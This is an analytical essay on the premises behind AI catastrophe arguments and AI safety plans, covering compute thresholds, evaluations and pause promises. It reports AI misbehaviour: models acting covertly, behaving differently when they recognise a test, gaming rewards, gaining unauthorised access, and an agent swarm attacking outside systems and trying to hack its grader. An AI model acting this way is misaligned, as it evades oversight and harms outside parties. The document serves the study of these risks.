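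Soares's strongest point is that anyone can write a similar chain of premises for the opposite conclusion. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%) and researchers take it seriously and competently address it (60%). The probability of survival is then 22.5%, and that of catastrophe is 77.5%. These are not his own estimates, but they show that the result depends heavily on which outcome is assumed to require several conditions.

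In reply, Carlsmith says that some conclusions do require many things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, which requires all three events. Merging steps to shorten a chain can hide a condition that the conclusion depends on. His own three-step version of the argument gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 4.6%, very close to the six-step result. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the number of steps determined his answer, because he was already used to the six-step figures.

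One way to judge a chain of premises is to ask how likely the conclusion would be without each one. Carlsmith's list does better on this test than the survival chain. Its step about damage is needed, because AI systems could hardly disempower humanity without first doing a trillion dollars' worth of damage or something comparable. The survival chain includes a premise that humanity has at least 20 years to prepare, but humanity could survive with less time if alignment turned out to be easy.

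Soares's point about later steps is harder to answer. Carlsmith told him he was considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI would be more likely to lose control altogether. The superforecasters' answers suggest the same weakness. Their figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate that all six would be true was 1%. Some of this gap may come from multiplying the medians of six sets of answers, since the product need not match the median direct estimate.

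### Will AI systems pursue goals?

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* is a separate, shorter case for the same conclusion. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and aggressively.

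In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, splits the usual argument into three premises: superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. She is looking for gaps in the argument and thinks some can probably be filled. For all three premises to be true with 90% probability, they have to average about 97% each. MIRI therefore needs to be almost certain of all three, while Carlsmith can seriously doubt each of his own premises and still be worried.

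According to MIRI, solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Any long plan keeps running into obstacles, so only a system that keeps finding ways round them will succeed. Within a game, the chess program Stockfish looks for another way to win whatever its opponent does, though it has no feelings about winning. A capable system trying to move a ball up a hill would treat a person standing in the way as it would treat a wall. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to shut it down or change its goal, since the ball would then be less likely to reach the top.

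Grace replies that "goal-directed" can describe very different systems. In the extreme case, a system always does whatever would best achieve its goal, which gives it a reason to seek control over everything. But a system can also reliably bring about a result without taking every opportunity to do so. An AI running Walmart could plan and forecast like a good executive and never consider manipulating everyone's brains to raise profits. Grace thinks customers would prefer this kind of system, just as employers often prefer people who follow rules to those who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. She accepts that some pressure towards the extreme kind exists, but says nobody has measured how strong it is or how much would be dangerous.

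The evidence from 2026 favours MIRI on one part of this question. MIRI had predicted that AI systems would look more goal-directed as they got better at long tasks. Systems can now usually complete tasks that take people three hours, so they can work towards a goal through many steps. But success on these tasks doesn't show whether a system would try to stop people interrupting it, or would want anything once it had finished, because a system that just persists at its task and a dangerous maximiser would both score well.

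### Will the goals be bad ones?

Developers train an AI system by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, not by writing goals into it, and they have little ability to see what goals it has acquired. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them wanting other things, such as sweet and fatty food. Those cravings used to help people survive, but became a problem once people invented junk food. MIRI expects AI systems to acquire similar substitutes for the goals their developers intended. Developers normally correct mistakes by trial and error, but they might not get a second try with a superintelligent system.

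The best objection is that a goal can be slightly wrong without being disastrous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an AI system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument for catastrophe works only if a system cares so little about people that it would accept all humanity being disempowered to reach its goal.

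The philosopher David Thorstad also questions instrumental convergence, the principle that power and resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will tend to seek them. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power is useful for many goals, that agents with those goals will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour keeping one's options open, but Thorstad argues that such theorems do not establish the third claim.

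He finds the experimental examples of bad goals unconvincing as well. A system whose task was to minimise the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another had learned to open chests with keys, and when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Both systems were very simple. Thorstad asked a far more capable one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and said its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

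Grace makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's older argument that human values are fragile. If someone listed everything people value but forgot boredom, for example, an AI system following the list might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace thinks people make this mistake when they write lists from memory. A child drawing a face may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs of faces almost never leave it out. AI systems that learn human values from large amounts of data may therefore make only small errors. She adds that only systems with very long-term goals would have a reason to take over the world. A player who only wants to win the current timed chess game, for example, has no use for more resources.

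MIRI replies that an AI system can answer an ethics test correctly without having human values. Grace concedes that her argument fails if training produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until its developers release it, because its real goals could then be almost anything. Such a system would have to know whether it was in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists that ability as a separate premise, alongside misalignment and power-seeking.

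GPT-4o's answer can't settle whether its goals are good, because a system pretending to have good goals would also refuse to give people tumours. The answer is still slight evidence of good goals, since worried readers would have taken the opposite answer as evidence for their view. If they treated the refusal as a sign of deception, they would repeat the CIA's mistake of taking failed searches for Iraq's mobile laboratories as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

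Thorstad's criticism weakens MIRI's conclusion more than Carlsmith's. If the leading arguments don't establish that a wide range of systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, nobody should be 97% sure of it. But Carlsmith's premise is that some systems in use would do so, and he never claimed it was established. A premise can have a 10% or 20% chance of being true even if no argument for it is convincing.

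### Could such systems prevail?

MIRI argues that AI will not stay at human level for long. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can often give a system more computing power by connecting more chips. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the best.

Grace objects that human power does not come mainly from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the world. The American benefits from knowledge that other people have accumulated and institutions that let them cooperate. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any person would therefore be far weaker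 than a society, especially one whose members had AI tools of their own. Its owners would also take the profits from its work, and they might hesitate to give important jobs to a system they didn't trust.

This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover by one moderately superhuman system, but weaker against a takeover by many of them. Grace thinks AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, the two advantages she says made humans powerful. Carlsmith points out that a system with enough computing power could run many copies of itself, and the comparison would then be between human society and a society of AIs.

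Grace also asks how much room there is to outperform people. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and she doubts that even a very clever system could predict the weather much further ahead than they can. In September 2026 AI solved an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, so there was plenty of room in mathematics. Her view makes this less surprising, because she expected the fastest progress where thinking is the main bottleneck and slower progress in fields such as medicine. The case for a takeover therefore depends on whether thinking is the main bottleneck there too. Soares thinks it is. He argues that a system clever enough to design microscopic machines could hire people online to make the first parts. Carlsmith notes that research and manufacturing can require laboratories, workers and a lot of equipment, which other people might notice.

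In *Nontrivial pillars of IABIED*, a supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares tries to identify the premises that their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), depends on, and lists three. The first is that general intelligence will beat specialised systems even in their own fields, so a specialised defensive AI will not be enough. The second is that a clever enough opponent will always find a way in that nobody thought to guard. The third is that engineers will soon outdo evolution at nearly everything. The supporter believes all three but is least comfortable with the third, because living things still grow and repair themselves better than anything people have built.

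This list is close to a key assumptions check by an insider, and like many such lists it was incomplete. One commenter, Mishka, pointed out another premise, that a good outcome requires being able to give an AI system any goal one chooses. Being able to instil a few carefully selected goals might be enough, and would be less useful to people with bad intentions. Another commenter counted seven steps in the argument and thought those about an AI system's motives were the weakest.

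Whether AI systems would prevail also depends on how people react to the first serious accidents. Soares expects people to learn little from them. He wrote that Covid-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and that he did not expect it to end risky experiments on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but offered a different one, the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building large computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but he thinks it is unlikely, because a system able to do that much harm could probably kill everyone.

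### What the sceptics assume

Sceptics also rely on premises, and their conclusions can fail in the same way. The public policy scholar Milton Mueller, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an illusion that distracts governments from real problems with digital technology. He denies that machines will have autonomous goals or unlimited power.

His premise about goals is load-bearing because, if machines do acquire goals that nobody intended, he can no longer say that they will only do what people direct them to do, and has to rely on limits to their power. Whether the premise is true depends on what "autonomous" means. The system that collected keys had not chosen its goal in any human sense, but its developers had not chosen it either. Thorstad, who rejects the main arguments for catastrophe, wrote in 2026 that some goals of this kind may well arise and escape detection.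 Mueller's premise is already false if it means that machines will never pursue unintended goals, but it is still open if it means that they will never pursue large ambitions of their own.

The premise about unlimited power is probably true, but it gives little support to the conclusion drawn from it. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI have enough power to overcome the people who resist it, and their power is limited too.

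In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the use of AI in the economy, which they expect to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones, and that this should expose a badly behaved system early.

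If AI spreads quickly instead, companies and governments lose the time they were supposed to spend learning from small failures. The evidence up to late 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew faster than superforecasters had expected, so customers were buying AI quickly. But AI had not yet greatly affected employment or economic output, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

The average speed of AI adoption across the economy may be the wrong measure for judging the risk of losing control. AI companies have been among the fastest to use AI in their own work, and METR guesses that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A dangerous system could appear inside such a company before hospitals and banks had adopted AI. The slow spread of AI is therefore good protection against sudden mass unemployment but much weaker protection against loss of control. The case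 against loss of control would then depend more on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about proving reliability. That argument works only if a system that behaves well on small tasks will also behave well on large ones, which MIRI denies.

### What experts have considered

These disputes are easy to find in print, but the experts whose opinions people cite may not have followed them. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety specialists. The disaster they described most often was a takeover by misaligned AI, though some rejected the assumptions behind it, and some worried more about a gradual loss of human influence or the collapse of institutions. When asked about their field's mistakes, they mentioned relying too much on theoretical arguments and being too insular. Seventeen interviews can't show how common these opinions are, but they show that some specialists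 challenge their own field's premises.

Experts in AI more generally know less about the argument. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Those least concerned about the risks were the least familiar with concepts like this.

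The survey does not show that scepticism comes from ignorance. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it. Still, most of those surveyed had apparently never considered the premise, so their low concern is weaker evidence against it than Thorstad's detailed criticism.

Selection also affects the people who worry about AI catastrophe. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and that this probably distorts his thinking in ways he can't fully correct. People who find the argument absurd rarely spend years writing a careful refutation, so the published objections may be weaker than the best possible ones.

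### Which premises are openly contested

The charge that the debate leaves its main premises unexamined is mostly wrong. Each of them has named critics who give reasons:

| Premise | If it is false | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people at most tasks is coming | The danger arrives much later or never | Salvaggio, Mueller |
| AI systems will pursue goals strongly enough to resist interference | Carlsmith's and MIRI's route to catastrophe closes, though people could still misuse AI | Grace, Mueller |
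| The goals will be bad enough to threaten humanity | Errors in alignment do limited harm | Grace, Thorstad |
| The systems will be able to prevail | People contain the damage and learn from it | Grace, the superforecasters |
| Machines will have no goals of their own | Mueller has to rely on limits to their power | MIRI, Carlsmith |
| Good behaviour on small tasks predicts good behaviour on large ones | Slow, careful adoption no longer exposes dangerous systems | MIRI |

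Whether the AI safety debate has missed a premise can depend on who counts as part of the debate. For example, the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project both expected very capable AI by 2100, so they shared the premise that it is coming. Salvaggio and Mueller dispute that premise, so the wider debate has not missed it, but a policy meeting without people like them could.

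People openly disagree about these premises, so they are neither unstated nor settled, but they can still be underweighted. Estimates of the chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity after doing a trillion dollars of damage range from the superforecasters' 5% to Soares's 95%. Both sides know about the premise and have heard some of the other's reasons, yet at least one of them is badly wrong about its probability.

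## What AI safety plans assume can be measured

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can support the same safety rules. Many of these rules depend on measurement. A law may apply only to models that took at least a certain amount of computing to train, and a company may release a model only after it has passed certain tests. If the measurements mean less than people think, the rules will not work as intended, however likely a catastrophe is.

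### Training compute and capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it to decide which models need special rules. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

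Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that California counts the computing power used in a model's original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. The state requires "large" developers to disclose how they manage risks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that a developer counts as large only if it also has annual revenue above $500 million.

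If compute is a poor guide to capability, lawmakers will miss some dangerous models and burden the developers of some harmless ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than the American threshold of 10^26. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

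Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that the disclosure doesn't show how much compute Anthropic's strongest models used. He thinks the top Claude models may still be above 10^26. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, so they can at least be compared with California's definition.

Outsiders had little chance of testing the premise, because companies usually keep their training compute secret. An earlier article from Brookings, an American think tank, put the 10^26 threshold several orders of magnitude above any existing model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at about 10^27. Models grew between the two estimates, but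 not enough to explain a gap of a thousandfold or more.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithms improve. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then related capability to training compute:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need exp(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a factor of about six.

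A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would then need 10^26/6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The estimate is very uncertain. It depends on a value of k from just three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the results range from no gain at all to a fiftyfold gain each year:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
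|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | Never |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve equally at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If recent improvements are like this, developers with less computing power will benefit less, and the figure of 2.8 × 10^24 is too low. The effect should be weaker here than in Davidson's example, because 2.8 × 10^24 and 10^26 differ by a factor of only 36, while the two scales in the example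 differ by a factor of 100,000.

Ho and colleagues estimate that, even before the recent acceleration, capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 for the best models overall. Better algorithms therefore supplied a little over half of the progress.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of thresholds can reply that lawmakers needed only an easy way to decide which developers to look at more closely, not an exact measure of danger. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 covers only companies that have trained a model at 10^26 operations, and these companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models. A small company can therefore tell that the law doesn't apply to it without hiring a lawyer to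 find out whether its model is dangerous.

A filter like this can raise many false alarms and still be useful, since a closer look will clear the harmless models, but that closer look won't catch dangerous models the filter misses. The revenue test doesn't catch them either, because a developer has to meet both tests to count as large. A company with billions in revenue would escape the duties of a large developer if all its models stayed below 10^26 operations. A single training run above that threshold would bring it in, so California's law may still cover Anthropic.

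Lawmakers knew the threshold might fail. In SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature says that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The law also provides for annual updates to its definitions. Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point but has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

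Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 would impose costs on smaller developers and favor the richest laboratories. At a sixfold yearly gain, it would also restore the original coverage for only about 15 months. If lawmakers keep lowering the threshold, it will eventually cover developers it was meant to exempt.

The AI safety debate gives too little weight to the premise that compute tracks capability. The people who relied on this premise stated it and planned to review it, but 14 months after California's governor signed SB 53, a leading developer revealed that most of its new models fell below the law's compute threshold.

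*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes slowing AI progress by limiting all the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, including experiments. Anthropic's disclosure hardly affects this plan. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though a single training run may not need much of it.

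International agreements are more exposed to the risk that dangerous training runs will keep getting smaller. backslashN points to a proposal called Plan A, in which developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every computing centre large enough to use them. If the runs keep shrinking, more unwatched centres will be large enough to carry them out.

### The search for a better number

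In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss to pace AI development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan replies that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. His comparison of four older OpenAI models uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built with the method of Ho and colleagues. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay:

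| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. A company could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a model look worse on a broad index, the company would have to weaken the product or lie about the results.

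Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add measures of what the finished model can do and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed some measures of this kind, including AI's share of the company's research. But testing a finished model works only if the tests are a good guide to what it will do.

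### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They also explain how test results for these capabilities will affect their decisions. Governments rely on the same tests indirectly. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, which officials can check. If models behave differently in use than in tests, a company could honestly report a good result and release a dangerous model.

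Tests can mislead for ordinary reasons. Ho and colleagues point out that scores depend heavily on the instructions a model gets, the software around it and how much computing it may use for each answer, all of which often differ in real products. Their scale of ability predicts the length of tasks a model can complete, accounting for 85% of the variation between models (R² = 0.85). But task length is also measured with tests, so the result shows that tests agree with one another, which they could do even if all of them were poor guides to real use.

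The best tests also become too easy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

A model may also recognise when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one random example from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human baseline was 92%.

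Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In another 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, so the training may have improved behaviour in real use by less than these figures suggest.

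Anthropic reported a similar problem that year with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model said that it might be in a test. Anthropic concluded that its tests needed to be more realistic. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

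### What a passed test is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would do serious harm in use. A harmful model fails a test unless it recognises the test, and a safe model always passes. The value of a pass then depends on how often a harmful model would recognise the test:

| Chance that a harmful model recognises the test | Chance that a model that passes is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
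| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

If a harmful model is certain to recognise the test, the developer learns nothing from it. More tests help only if they differ enough. If a harmful model has an independent 50% chance of recognising each of five tests, it would recognise all five only 3% of the time, and passing them all would reduce the risk to 0.35%. If the tests are so similar that the model recognises either all of them or none, the risk stays at 5.3%. Correlated errors misled election forecasters in the same way in 2016.

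There are reasons to think that recognising a test is often less harmful than in the worst case, which the table shows. A well-behaved model could recognise a test and do exactly what it would have done anyway. A model that often suspects a test in real use would behave well there too, whatever its reason. Some models may even behave worse in tests than in use, because they treat an artificial situation as a game. Besides counting how often a model recognises tests, developers therefore need to find out how much its behaviour changes with its belief that it is in one, as the o3 researchers tried to do.

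The results of Anthropic's latest audit are hard to interpret. In automated tests of four related models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the most capable, Claude Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for awareness of being tested, so its lower misalignment score may reflect better behaviour, recognition of the audit, or both. Kaplan acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary.

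Models' behaviour in real use provides a check on test results, but it comes late. GovAI reports that models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A test just before release comes too late to catch harm a model has already done inside the company.

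Developers and independent researchers have properly examined the premise that tests predict behaviour in use. They have measured one of the main ways it can fail, published results that weaken their own safety claims, and started to change their tests. Safety plans still depend on the premise, which could still fail, and some observers doubt that the process built on it can keep up. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the company's process for judging new models was "breaking down". Whether developers would hold back a model because of a worrying test is a separate question.

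### From present models to stronger ones

Researchers can study only the models they have, but safety plans also have to work for models nobody has built yet. A developer who finds that a training method makes today's models honest, or that a monitor catches their mistakes, usually hopes to use the same method or monitor on the next generation. If such results don't carry over, years of safety research could falsely reassure people about the future models that matter most.

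A good example is the text that many models write while working through a problem. Developers often have a second AI system read this reasoning, together with the model's actions, and try to stop the model before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked how well this oversight works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models, including the usefulness of their visible reasoning, are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

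If models' visible reasoning becomes less informative, it will also be harder to tell when they recognise a test. Researchers often learn this because the model mentions the test in its reasoning. A fall in such mentions could then mean that models recognise fewer tests or just that they write less about them.

Kaplan's audit is some evidence for continuity. The four models went through the later stages of training at about the same time, and those that started from stronger pretrained models scored lower for misaligned behaviour. He says several generations of Claude have followed this pattern. He thinks more capable models generalise better from what developers teach them, and expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor, so greater capability would help safety as well as increase the need for it.

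Frequent releases also make each extrapolation shorter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within a few months, and they scored 169.9, 174.6 and 179.4 on the company's capability index. A developer who tests every new model needs results to carry over only to the next one. A developer who doesn't retest is layering, because the original result has to hold through every later generation. If a result has a 95% chance of surviving each new generation, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. The steps between models may be getting bigger, though, since Anthropic's best unreleased model in November 2026 scored 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2.

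The main argument against continuity is that developers change their training methods as well as their models' capability. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. They note that extending the trend in September 2024 would have given too low a forecast, probably because companies were about to introduce models that reason at length before answering. Safety results could likewise stop holding when training methods change.

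Kaplan gives a reason to expect this from reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in the rewards of just one can train a model to score highly in ways nobody intended. According to 机器之心, he connects some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. His evidence that stronger pretrained models behave better may therefore not apply to models made stronger by much more reinforcement learning.

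MIRI's more basic objection is that no model has yet been in a position to take control, so developers have no direct evidence about how one would behave, however many models behave well while people can still correct them. This is a good reason to doubt that safety results will carry over to superintelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will carry over to next year's model. Results from each new model still provide some evidence about the one after it.

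Safety researchers have discussed the continuity premise for years but have not settled it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the institute warned in May 2026 that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models, as Dewar advises planners to do with signposts. Some still weakened faster than it had expected. If the people watching most closely were surprised within seven months, others have probably underweighted the premise too.

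## What AI safety plans assume about who will act and how harm would come

A worrying test result protects people only if someone then holds the model back, so safety plans depend on assumptions about people as well as about measurements. Many plans assume that developers or governments will slow down when they get a clear warning, and that a careful developer can stay ahead of its rivals and use that lead to work on safety. Many also treat a misaligned AI system seizing control as the main danger, which makes alignment the main remedy.

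### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safety measures each would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Many people took this as a firm promise. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens.

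Other companies made similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. In April 2025 OpenAI added a condition to its safety framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's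 RSP v3.0* calls this version the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's stated reasons concerned its rivals and the law, not new evidence that its models were safe. The promise had depended on competitors being slow or cautious enough for a pause to be practical, so anyone who counted on the promise was also relying on that premise.

### What the warnings of 2026 changed

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a warning for the whole industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were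 too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now wanted companies to slow down. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously.

A public incident had therefore helped change at least one chief executive's mind. Safety warnings inside OpenAI had less effect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed them months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

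On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In a paragraph reprinted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he added that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is therefore evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but not that a bad test result would make it do so.

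A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the pause on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to verify the pause.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time such measures gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

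| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

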